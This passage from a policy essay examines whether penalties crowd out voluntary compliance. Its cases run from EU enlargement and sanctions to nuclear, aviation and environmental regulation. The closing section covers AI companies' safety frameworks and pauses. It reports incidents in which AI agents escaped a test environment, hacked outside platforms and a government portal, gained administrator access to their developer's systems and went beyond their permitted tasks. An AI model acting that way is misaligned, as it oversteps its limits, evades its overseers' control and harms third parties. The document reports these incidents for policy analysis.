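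Compliance did not fall. Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, found that during the first four years virtually all of the new members complied better with EU law than virtually all of the old ones. Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, extended the comparison to every enlargement since 1973. They counted "reasoned opinions", the formal warnings that the European Commission sends to a government when informal talks about a suspected breach have failed. The number of warnings depends on how much EU law exists and how strict the Commission is, so they divided each group's figure by the median for the older members in the same year, and tracked the result for about ten years.

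Three of the four groups did better than the older members. The exception was the southern group, Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s and by their sixth year of membership had more than twice as many warnings as the older members. The eastern countries were also relatively poor, with weak administrations, so the usual theories predicted a similar record. Börzel and Sedelmeier attribute the difference to the conditions the eastern candidates had to meet before entry. If that is right, the countries that had faced the stronger material inducement complied better after it ended, the opposite of what crowding out predicts.

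Several explanations of this don't require any commitment. The new members still wanted EU money, although so had the southern countries. The EU's Court of Justice could also fine them, which it couldn't do until November 1993, when most of the southern countries' first ten years of membership were over. Laws already passed stay in force unless someone repeals them, but that inertia cannot explain why the eastern members adopted new EU directives at least as quickly as the older members. Administrative capacity can explain it. *Compliance after conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) suggests that candidates built specialized units for putting EU law into effect. A good unit will keep turning directives into national law whether or not its minister cares about them. Sedelmeier (2008) also suggests that years of assessment had made these governments more sensitive to shaming. That would be crowding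 in, since a material inducement would have strengthened the pressure to conform.

The new members may also have complied mainly on paper. *Capitalist diversity and compliance* (Ademmer, 2018) cites research suggesting that they do well at writing EU law into their statute books but struggle to apply it. The Commission relies heavily on complaints from citizens and businesses to find out about poor application, and may receive fewer where such groups are weak. Börzel and Sedelmeier considered this gap between law and practice and rejected it as an explanation for the eastern members' good record.

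The political conditions of entry, such as independent courts, fared worse. The governments of Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015 weakened their courts, which a country could hardly have done while its application was pending. Both countries had become democracies in 1989 and 1990, before the EU offered them membership, so they had a commitment of their own that the conditions could have crowded out. But the loss of the entry incentive is enough to explain why these governments felt free to act. Neither moved against the courts until at least six years after entry. Nobody can observe how committed the two countries would be to independent courts if the EU had never required them. Epstein and Sedelmeier, in a volume on the region after enlargement, found that the effects of conditions varied by country and issue.

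### Rewards for states

EU membership was a reward, and the evidence from individuals suggests that rewards do less damage to other motives than punishments do. Van Aaken and Simsek argue that international lawyers have neglected rewards. They define a reward as an improvement on what the target expected, and a penalty as a loss relative to that expectation. Expectations can change, so lifting a sanction that a country expected to continue is a reward, and ending a subsidy it counted on is a penalty. Van Aaken and Simsek also distinguish rewards for joining a treaty from rewards for complying with it. EU entry was mainly a reward for joining, which is why so many people worried about what would happen after countries joined.

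A purely calculating government would treat a reward and a penalty of the same size as equivalent. If it gains $20 from a breach, either a $21 penalty for the breach or a $21 reward for complying should stop it. Van Aaken and Simsek expect real governments to respond differently, because threats produce anger and a fear of looking weak. People also take more risks to avoid a loss, so a ruler who represses opponents because he fears losing power may respond to threatened sanctions with more repression. A reward gives him something to show his supporters. Van Aaken and Simsek cite Emilie Hafner-Burton's finding that trade agreements tying benefits to human rights improved their members' human rights records.

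Rewards also lead states to disclose more. A state has a strong incentive to hide a breach from a body that will punish it, but it has to admit a problem to get help and document its compliance to earn a reward.

The main danger of rewarding a state for returning to compliance is that others may misbehave first to get the same reward. Van Aaken and Simsek would therefore penalize bad-faith breaches before offering anything, so they see rewards as an addition to penalties. Rewards can also crowd out commitment, for example when a country that receives aid feels controlled by the donor. Praise seems to strengthen people's motivation, but van Aaken and Simsek say its effect on governments depends on whether they comply partly out of intrinsic motivation.

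In her reply, *Rewarding in International Human Rights Law?*, McInerney-Lankford objects to paying governments for respecting human rights. She argues that these rights belong to people, not states, and that rewarding a government for not torturing anyone would be absurd. She also argues that rewards could undermine the non-instrumental reasons for compliance and deprive human rights law of its expressive function. Her argument is moral but includes a prediction about the effects of rewards, for which she offers no data.

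Turkey shows how hard it is to tell whether a state that meets a membership condition also believes in it. Its parliament abolished the death penalty in stages between 2002 and 2004, while the government was trying to open EU membership talks, which began in 2005. After the failed coup of 2016, when Turkey had little prospect of joining, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan repeatedly said he would approve a bill to bring the death penalty back. Parliament has not passed one. The public's readiness to discuss executions again may mean that abolition never became a conviction. But EU officials had warned that restoring the death penalty would end the talks, so the fact that Turkey has not restored it does not prove conviction either.

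### Daily fines on Poland

The penalty most like the one in Haifa is a charge that grows as long as the breach continues. The EU's Court of Justice imposed two of these on Poland in 2021. In September it imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day because the Turów lignite mine, near the Czech border, had kept operating despite an order to stop. In October it imposed another, of €1 million a day, because the government had not suspended a chamber of the Supreme Court that could discipline judges.

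The Polish government carried on and refused to pay the fines, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had already ruled that the Court had no power to issue such orders about the Polish judiciary. Treating a fine as a price would mean paying it and accepting that it may be charged, so the dispute over judges looks more like defiance than a purchase. The dispute over the mine came closer to a purchase, because the government argued that closing Turów would endanger electricity supplies and cost the country far more than the fine. The mine kept working until the Czech and Polish governments settled the case in February 2022.

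Poland replaced the disciplinary chamber in July 2022, and the following April the Court halved the penalty because the reform partly complied with its order. The fine may not have caused the reform, because the Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money, partly over the same issue. At €1 million a day, the fine added up to about 1 percent of that in a year.

A smaller threat had worked earlier. In November 2017 the Court warned Poland that it would have to pay at least €100,000 a day if it kept logging in the Białowieża forest. The logging soon largely stopped, and Poland paid nothing. The most likely reason for the difference is that control of the courts was central to the governing party's programme and logging was not.

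None of this shows that the fines weakened a commitment to EU law. In Börzel and Sedelmeier's data, which end in 2015, Poland already had one of the poorer compliance records in the EU. The governing party lost its majority in 2023, and the next government promised to restore the independence of the courts. Polish judges and voters who had opposed the changes were evidently still committed to EU law after the fines.

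### Sanctions on South Africa and pressure on China

Apartheid South Africa faced a compulsory UN arms embargo from 1977 and much wider trade and financial sanctions from the mid-1980s. If penalties crowd out voluntary commitment, white South Africans should have resented the pressure and supported apartheid more strongly, and any reform made under pressure should have unravelled once the sanctions ended.

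The resentment was visible for a time. In an August 1985 speech, President P. W. Botha warned foreigners not to push his country too far. In the whites-only election of 1987, the Conservative Party, which rejected even his limited reforms, became the main opposition. But in a March 1992 referendum, 69 percent of white voters chose to continue negotiating an end to white rule. During the campaign, supporters had warned that a "no" vote would bring sanctions back.

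Apartheid did not return after the sanctions ended, but South Africa is a poor test of crowding out because the 1994 election gave power to people who had fought apartheid for decades. The country's new commitment to racial equality therefore did not depend on whether white officials had changed their minds. It's also unclear how much the sanctions contributed to the end of apartheid. *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), by the economist Philip Levy, gave more weight to black political opposition, the rising cost of the apartheid system and the fall of the Soviet Union.

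South Africa also built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, the same month the United States lifted most of its sanctions, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. Sanctions may have helped, since giving up the bombs was a way back into normal relations with other countries. De Klerk could also give a simpler reason, that the bombs no longer had a clear purpose because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The government had refused to join the treaty for over twenty years, so there was little commitment for the sanctions to crowd out. After 1994, the new government, whose officials had not built the bombs or faced the sanctions, became a prominent supporter of the treaty.

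In May 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would renew China's normal tariff rates the next year only if China made significant progress on human rights. A year later he conceded that China had not done so, but renewed the rates anyway.

If a material threat turns a matter of principle into a bargain, we would expect concessions that can be counted and timed, with little change in underlying practice. China's response roughly fit this pattern. It released some prominent prisoners in the spring of 1994, shortly before the deadline, while detaining others. American companies were lobbying hard to keep the trade, so the Chinese government had good reason to doubt that the threat would be carried out.

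But China's government was already bargaining over prisoners in this way. It freed the dissident Wei Jingsheng in September 1993, days before the vote on its bid to host the Olympic Games, and detained him again the next spring. It released him a second time in November 1997, shortly after President Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington and long after the trade threat had ended. In both cases the government was bargaining for prestige. The simplest reading is that the leadership never accepted the norm and learned from outsiders what it could gain by releasing a prisoner. A study of crowding out would have to look for officials or legal reformers in China who lost influence because human rights had become a trade issue, and the timing of prisoner releases can't show whether there were any.

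### Criticism of governments that have made a promise

Outside pressure can also take the form of public criticism. The political scientist Ann Marie Clark studied this in *The Normative Context of Human Rights Criticism*, a chapter in the same 2013 book as Goodman and Jinks's. Using data on many countries over many years, she tested whether behaviour after criticism by UN human rights bodies differed between countries that had ratified the relevant treaties and those that had not. Among countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture, criticism was associated with improvement.

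This is probably because critics can hold a government that has ratified to its own promise, and campaigners at home can do the same. Clark's finding counts against the idea that outside pressure in general provokes defiance. It supports Goodman and Jinks's account of acculturation more than it tests crowding out, because criticism is not a material inducement. However, governments choose whether to ratify, and those that do may already care more about foreign opinion. If so, ratification would only show which governments respond to criticism, without making them more responsive.

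Some scholars believe that international pressure does harm. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2021), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, divide the possible causes into backlash, trade-offs between goals, and "counteraction", in which a government reduces the abuse that outsiders are watching and replaces it with another. Counteraction would be a serious problem for any treaty, because it resembles crowding out in conduct that no inspector covers. Scholars who claim to have found it usually show that the targeted abuse fell after pressure and another rose. Strezhnev and colleagues argue that this does not establish counteraction, since the pressure, or whatever prompted it, could have affected the second abuse directly. They re-examined two prominent findings of counteraction and judged the evidence for both weak.

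### Demanding agreements and threats that work unseen

The enforcement view, which holds that members are tempted to cheat, relies heavily on George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom's 1996 article *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need larger penalties. They point to trade and European integration, where governments strengthened enforcement as they took on more demanding obligations.

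Crowding out can ruin a shallow agreement that adds a small penalty, but for a deep agreement it only raises the size of a penalty that the treaty needed anyway. Suppose that a government complies whenever its commitment plus the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from cheating. Its commitment is worth 3 units and, in the worst case, any penalty destroys all of it. Under a shallow treaty, where cheating would gain 2, the government complies without a penalty, but a penalty of 1 would make it cheat because only that 1 would be left. Under a deep treaty, where cheating would gain 10, commitment alone is not enough. The treaty needs a penalty of 7 if there is no crowding out and 10 if crowding out is complete. This reasoning ignores conduct that a treaty cannot check, where a penalty could not make up for the lost commitment.

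*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) provides the best evidence that penalties on states can work. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions on countries seeking nuclear weapons much more credible. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way, but the threat of them has deterred governments from starting one. The countries most dependent on American trade and protection did not start programmes, and the governments that did were mostly isolated ones with little to lose. He supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which abandoned weapons programmes under American pressure.

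Miller measured whether governments pursued the bomb, so his results are compatible with crowding out among those that did not. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Japan has also depended on American protection for decades, but its public has remained largely opposed to nuclear weapons. North Korea's arsenal and the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki explain this contrast better than the American laws do, so the survey is weak evidence that decades of abstaining under threat left South Koreans with little conviction against the bomb.

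### Why punished states are a misleading sample

Studies that count successful sanctions report low success rates. The best-known one, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, found at least partial success in 34 percent of cases. Robert Pape applied stricter criteria to an earlier edition of their list and accepted only about 5 percent as successes. A study of UN sanctions aimed at particular people or sectors found that they changed the target's behaviour about 10 percent of the time. Van Aaken and Simsek, who cite all three studies, note that nobody can observe the breaches that sanctions prevented.

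Suppose that 100 governments would start a banned programme if no one objected. A credible threat of sanctions stops 80 of them. The other 20 go ahead and are sanctioned, and four of those then give up. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed gives a success rate of 20 percent, although the policy stopped 84 of the 100 governments.

The same selection hides crowding out. The 20 governments that defied the threat probably cared least about the norm, so they had little commitment to lose. Any loss would be among the 80 that gave way, which do not appear in the list because nobody sanctioned them. They now abstain partly because of the threat, so a loss of commitment would show only if the threat lapsed. Studies of imposed sanctions are therefore likely to understate both the deterrent effect and the harm to commitment.

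Other kinds of selection make penalties look more harmful than they are. Outsiders usually impose sanctions when a government's conduct is getting worse, and such declines often continue. Dursun Peksen found that governments under economic sanctions came to respect human rights less. The sanctions may have caused part of this, since a government short of money and afraid of unrest may arrest more people, but part may be a decline that began before the sanctions.

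Successful cases can also mislead. The EU admitted only countries that had met its conditions, so the eastern members' good record is that of a group chosen for its ability to comply. Sanctions tend to end when a government concedes or falls, as in South Africa, and good conduct afterwards may be due more to the new government than to the sanctions.

The Haifa study avoided these problems because the economists chose which centres had a fine, regardless of how parents behaved. Among the state cases, Miller's study comes closest to this, because the American laws changed the threat for many countries at about the same time, whatever each had been doing. A comparable test of commitment would follow countries through such a change and record what their officials said about the norm in private, how much the countries did beyond the legal minimum, and what happened when the threat weakened.

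## Enforcement and safety culture in regulated industries

Power companies, airlines and chemical plants have worked for decades under inspectors and fines while also running their own safety programmes, so they resemble an AI developer under a treaty more closely than parents, students or governments do. Most studies of these industries count violations or accidents, but a fall in either does not show whether companies' own efforts grew or shrank. A few researchers have observed both the outside pressure and the companies' efforts, and their results suggest that those efforts depend on the kind of pressure as well as the amount.

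### Promises kept and broken under the Clean Air Act

Companies often promise to police themselves, but such promises are easy to make when nobody checks them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep them. Their sample covered American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, from 1993 to 2003.

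The promises came from a programme of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1995 the agency has waived or reduced penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A plant that uses the programme also promises to prevent repeat violations. Short and Toffel treated this as a commitment to self-regulate, then checked whether the plant's compliance practices and results improved.

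Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when they and their competitors faced heavy inspection. They were also more likely to do so when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

People usually call both inspections and threats "enforcement", but they affect promises differently. Regular inspections make it likely that someone will notice a broken promise, which gives a plant's environmental manager an argument when she asks for next year's budget, but they don't explain why the plant made the promise. When a letter tells a company to audit itself or face a fine, the threat explains why the company promises, and the promise itself meets the letter's demand. The theories of reputation and overjustification both predict that such a promise will be weak, because neither outsiders nor the plant's own staff can take it as a sign that the company cares.

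A simpler explanation for the result about threats is that they draw promises from reluctant plants. Suppose that 40 plants out of 100 would promise unprompted and 32 of them would keep their word. A threat persuades another 40 to promise, and ten of these follow through. The share of promises kept falls from 80 percent to about half, although no plant has become less committed and ten more now police themselves. Short and Toffel did consider differences between plants, and found that those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. But a plant's record is only a rough guide to how willing it was.

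Companies also fear inspections partly because they can lead to fines, so the study does not show that surveillance would work without penalties. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional deterrence.

The finding about competitors fits the experiments in which players cooperated more when they knew that others would face punishment. Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan found something similar in a 2005 study that surveyed 233 American firms about environmental penalties. About 63 percent said they had taken some action after hearing about a penalty against another company, though most of these firms were already obeying the law for other reasons. The researchers concluded that the news mainly reminded firms to check their routines and reassured them that they were not foolish to comply.

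### Peer review among nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other power companies to every plant about once every two years. When the 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill came out, the visits covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The team tells the company's chief executive what it found, and INPO gives the plant a numerical rating. Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the commission investigating the spill that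 the aim was excellence rather than regulatory compliance. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, he says that during its first 15 years INPO persuaded some unresponsive companies to shut down plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed particular problems.

Power companies accept this from competitors because each depends on the others' conduct. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this dependence. An accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant, and the industry supported INPO for this reason, according to a document in the files of the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors). The companies also depend on each other financially, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to help pay for the damage from a serious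 accident at any other.

A poor INPO rating can be expensive as well as embarrassing, because the industry's collective insurance company considers it when setting premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger and scathing critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO is therefore a poor example of commitment without material inducement. Its members face a financial penalty for poor safety, but the people who judge their safety run reactors themselves.

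The arrangement also depends on the regulator's power. A memorandum of agreement between the NRC and INPO describes their work as complementary and states that it does not diminish the NRC's authority. Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show why INPO needs that authority behind it. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Early the next year, with the plant still shut, INPO sent a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

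The industry's performance improved greatly. According to Ellis, a typical reactor produced 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, and other things changed over the same period. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and from the late 1990s about half of the reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors that changed hands with those that did not and found that safety improved after the sales. If she is right, a stronger profit motive did not erode safety culture in this industry.

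Critics have questioned the roles of both the NRC and INPO. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accuses the NRC of favouring the industry and of leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a complaint that the NRC might be treating INPO's evaluations as a substitute for its own oversight. Neither the NRC nor INPO prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the coolant. The plant had been through years of peer reviews, and the NRC's performance indicators had put it in the best category.

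If peer pressure depends on a strong regulator, INPO should become less effective as the NRC weakens. Researchers may soon be able to test this. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026), a summary of a discussion held that February, lists recent challenges to the NRC's independence and suggests that INPO could publicly defend it.

The offshore oil industry considered copying INPO after Deepwater Horizon. *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, a National Academies report, argues that a similar institute for oil would need to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and include every company operating offshore. The industry had created its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but made it part of the trade association. Oil companies also don't share liability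 the way reactor operators do, so they have less reason to discipline each other.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry.

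The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and controllers to report such incidents. Many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

NASA removes the names from each report and sends the identifying slip back to its author. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, it may still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend the licence, provided that:

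- the person reported the incident to NASA within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.

A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no protection. The system does not cover accidents either, and the authorities investigate those separately.

Two European cases suggest that fear of punishment can sharply reduce incident reporting. Danish air traffic controllers used to report about 15 incidents a year. In 2001 Denmark introduced a law that made reporting compulsory but also confidential and free of punishment, and in the first year controllers filed more than 900 reports. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which an airliner had to abort its take-off because another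 aircraft was crossing the runway. Incident reports then fell by half, according to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

These are before-and-after comparisons in single countries, and the Danish law also introduced a duty to report, which could explain part of the increase. But a rise from 15 to more than 900 is hard to attribute to the duty alone, since a controller who did not report a minor incident was unlikely to be caught.

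The evidence supports a narrower claim than crowding out. Danish controllers began reporting several incidents a day as soon as the law protected them, so they probably cared about safety all along and kept quiet under the old rules because reporting was risky. A regulator can therefore keep severe penalties for deliberate violations and still hear about mistakes, as long as it credibly protects the people who report them. The American waiver is itself a material inducement, so some pilots may file reports mainly to protect themselves, but those reports can still be useful.

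Protection for companies is riskier than protection for individuals, because a company can use it to delay fixing a problem. The FAA also waives fines for airlines that disclose their own violations and correct them at once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

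### Starting with persuasion and escalating

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known scheme for combining goodwill with penalties, a pyramid of enforcement. At the bottom, where most cases should end, an inspector explains the problem and tries to persuade the company to fix it. If that fails, the regulator sends a formal warning, followed by fines, criminal charges, suspension and, at the top, permanent loss of the company's licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company does not cooperate and back down when it does.

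Ayres and Braithwaite note that an inspector cannot tell at first whether a manager is committed to the rules, is calculating whether to break them or does not know how to follow them. Beginning with persuasion avoids insulting committed managers and shows ignorant ones what to do. A calculating manager might exploit this gentleness, but he has a reason to cooperate immediately if he is sure that the regulator will otherwise take harsher action. The threat of heavy penalties therefore allows the regulator to begin gently. The regulator also needs intermediate steps, because companies know that a regulator that can only talk or close the business will rarely dare to close it.

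Escalation takes time and repeated contact, so it suits a factory that an inspector visits every year. But when a first violation could be a catastrophe, the regulator needs a severe penalty or a physical barrier from the start.

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested parts of this reasoning in Australian nursing homes. They interviewed the directors of 410 homes shortly after inspections and looked at the homes' compliance at the next inspection, about two years later. Homes whose directors felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy improved more than the others. Inspectors who clearly disapproved of wrongdoing while treating the director with respect got better results than those who humiliated directors or tolerated wrongdoing without criticism. Braithwaite and Makkai had also asked directors how likely punishment was and how much it would hurt, and found that the answers explained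 little about which homes complied. Feldman cites this last study as evidence that deterrence explains little of people's compliance.

The directors described their treatment before the second inspection, which supports the view that trust improved compliance. But the study did not randomly assign how inspectors treated directors, and an inspector may have trusted a director because she could see that the home was already improving. The homes also faced a regulator that could cut off their government funding, so the evidence does not show that trust would work without a serious threat.

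### When goodwill is enough

Feldman's questions for policymakers include how much of the population must cooperate and how measurable the behaviour is. A town that wants less rubbish can rely on goodwill if most residents have it, because a few who refuse to recycle do little damage, but a country with a hundred reactors needs good conduct at all of them. The behaviour that matters most in a reactor, such as an operator's readiness to admit confusion, is hard to measure, so penalties cannot easily replace goodwill where it is missing. For reactors, the first question therefore favours penalties and the second favours goodwill, which is one reason the nuclear industry uses both inspectors and peers.

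In more recent work, Feldman argues that researchers have paid too little attention to which motives a law damages. Suppose someone recycles to protect the environment and to impress her neighbours. A fine for not recycling makes her conduct less impressive, but it does not change her belief that recycling helps the environment. Feldman expects penalties to weaken beliefs about facts less than they weaken moral or social motives. By that reasoning, an engineer who checks a valve because she knows how it fails should keep checking it whatever the fine.

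Feldman also notes that most crowding-out research has studied payments rather than laws. In many areas the government creates the duty, so people had no earlier motive to follow it. Even people who want to comply can fail, as when a builder tries to follow a complicated building code and gets it wrong. Feldman thinks trusted governments can more easily strengthen commitment through regulation, which agrees with the German survey on lockdown measures. He draws these conclusions mostly from research on individuals, so for companies they are only hypotheses.

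### When a regulator grades safety culture

The NRC came close to measuring companies' safety culture and penalizing those that scored badly. After Three Mile Island, it commissioned research in 1982 to help it evaluate how well companies managed their plants, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), a scholarly blog post. The researchers could not supply the numbers and proven correlations with safety that the NRC wanted, and the industry resisted inspections of its management. In the mid-1980s the NRC left the matter to INPO. Many at the NRC also believed that judging how a company ran its business would destroy the company's sense of responsibility for safety, which is in effect a crowding-out argument. After further mishaps the NRC began to judge management anyway, and its relations with the industry became bitter. The NRC's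 2011 policy statement on safety culture sets out expectations but has no legal force.

Opponents of grading argue that it turns safety culture into paperwork. Inspectors have to ask for things they can see, such as survey results, training records and minutes of safety meetings. Managers then work on producing good records. Employees notice that the company cares about the forms and start to treat safety as the compliance department's job.

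Evidence supports parts of this story. Gunningham and Darren Sinclair studied large Australian mining companies whose head offices had invested heavily in formal safety systems. They found in 2009 that the systems worked poorly at mines where workers and middle managers distrusted the company, because people there filled in the forms without changing how they worked. But they mainly distrusted the company's own management, so better regulation alone would not have solved the problem. Braithwaite and his colleagues also found that American nursing-home inspectors, who had to check more than 500 detailed rules, agreed with each other less than Australian inspectors who judged homes against 31 broad standards. The detailed rules made the grades less reliable, even though they made them look more objective.

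INPO complicates the argument because it also grades plants, and its grades affect their insurance premiums. Unlike a regulator, it keeps its ratings confidential and uses reviewers who do the same work as the people they assess. Such reviewers are harder to satisfy with neat records. Devanney still complains that INPO has itself become preoccupied with paperwork. Any organization that judges others by their records seems to face this problem, whoever runs it.

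### Who in a company has a motive to lose

One could object that none of this involves crowding out, because a company exists to make money and has no conscience for penalties to weaken. The usual example is Ford. Hollander-Blumoff's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations* (2011) describes a memo comparing the $137.5 million total cost of adding an $11 part to reduce fires in Pinto cars with the $49.5 million Ford put on the deaths and injuries from those fires. She suggests that the prospect of paying damages had crowded out Ford's motive to protect its customers, but adds in a footnote that its managers may never have had that motive.

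The famous memo shows how Ford argued with a regulator over a proposed rule, but it is weak evidence of why engineers designed the Pinto as they did. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator, about fires after rollovers in American cars and light trucks generally. Its cost estimate of $137.5 million covers 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each, and Ford built only about three million Pintos.

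A company's motives are those of particular people, who are easier to identify in a hazardous industry than in a ministry. Nurses, pilots and engineers learn standards in training, carry them from one employer to the next, and may lose their licence or their colleagues' respect if they abandon them. The pilots who write to NASA and the directors whom Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed are examples. Whether their standards affect what the company does depends on who makes the decision. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued against launching in the cold. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company's managers approved the launch, although the engineers' commitment to safety had not changed.

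A penalty can strengthen or weaken a company's commitment to safety. It can help a safety engineer make her case, because she can tell her superiors what an accident would cost. It can also lead the company to leave safety decisions to lawyers, who may advise her not to put her doubts in writing.

Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to operate safely even if none of its managers feels morally obliged to. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* quotes the Deepwater Horizon commission's warning that the whole oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. This motive is self-interested, but it does not depend on a regulator. A penalty can weaken it, as Bénabou and Tirole describe, by making good conduct look like fear of a fine.

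Hollander-Blumoff argues that crowding out need not matter where society really wants to prevent something, because it can raise the penalty until companies comply whether or not they care. That works only where an inspector can see whether a company has complied.

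## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, with and without penalties

A penalty can crowd out only commitment that already exists. The case against heavy penalties in an AI treaty therefore depends on how much AI companies would do for safety if they faced no penalties. Their record in 2025 and 2026 suggests that they would make some effort, but that competition reduces it over time.

### Promises, disclosures and pauses

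By the beginning of 2025, the usual form of voluntary commitment was a safety framework, in which a company names dangerous abilities that its models might acquire, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will have in place by then. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one, and by the end of February 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published at least a draft. No law required these frameworks at the time, but California has since required the largest developers to publish them.

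Companies may have published safety frameworks because they believed in them, because their rivals had, or to persuade governments that a law was unnecessary. A framework requires little of a company until a model reaches one of its thresholds, so publishing one is weak evidence of commitment. Some companies also kept the option of weakening their commitments. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

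Admitting an accident is harder for a company, but some AI companies have done it. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced this on 21 July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It later published a technical report and let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Anthropic published a report on breakouts by its own models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and that none so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in state laws. Much of this disclosure therefore went beyond what American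 law required.

AI companies have not always disclosed incidents promptly. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

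Stopping work is the biggest sacrifice, because a developer that stops may fall behind its competitors. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in late September it paused training of its most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts the September pause as the second such pause since July. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for public release in October, which had gone beyond its permitted tasks in internal tests.

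The pauses are the best evidence that at least one company will make a real sacrifice for safety without a legal order. They don't clearly show internalized commitment, because OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI's experimental agents had also broken into its own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. Any company would want to stop that, even if it didn't care about the public. By September OpenAI also knew that investigators were looking at its conduct.

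### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's 2023 framework contained an unusually strong promise to pause the training of more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework and removed that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

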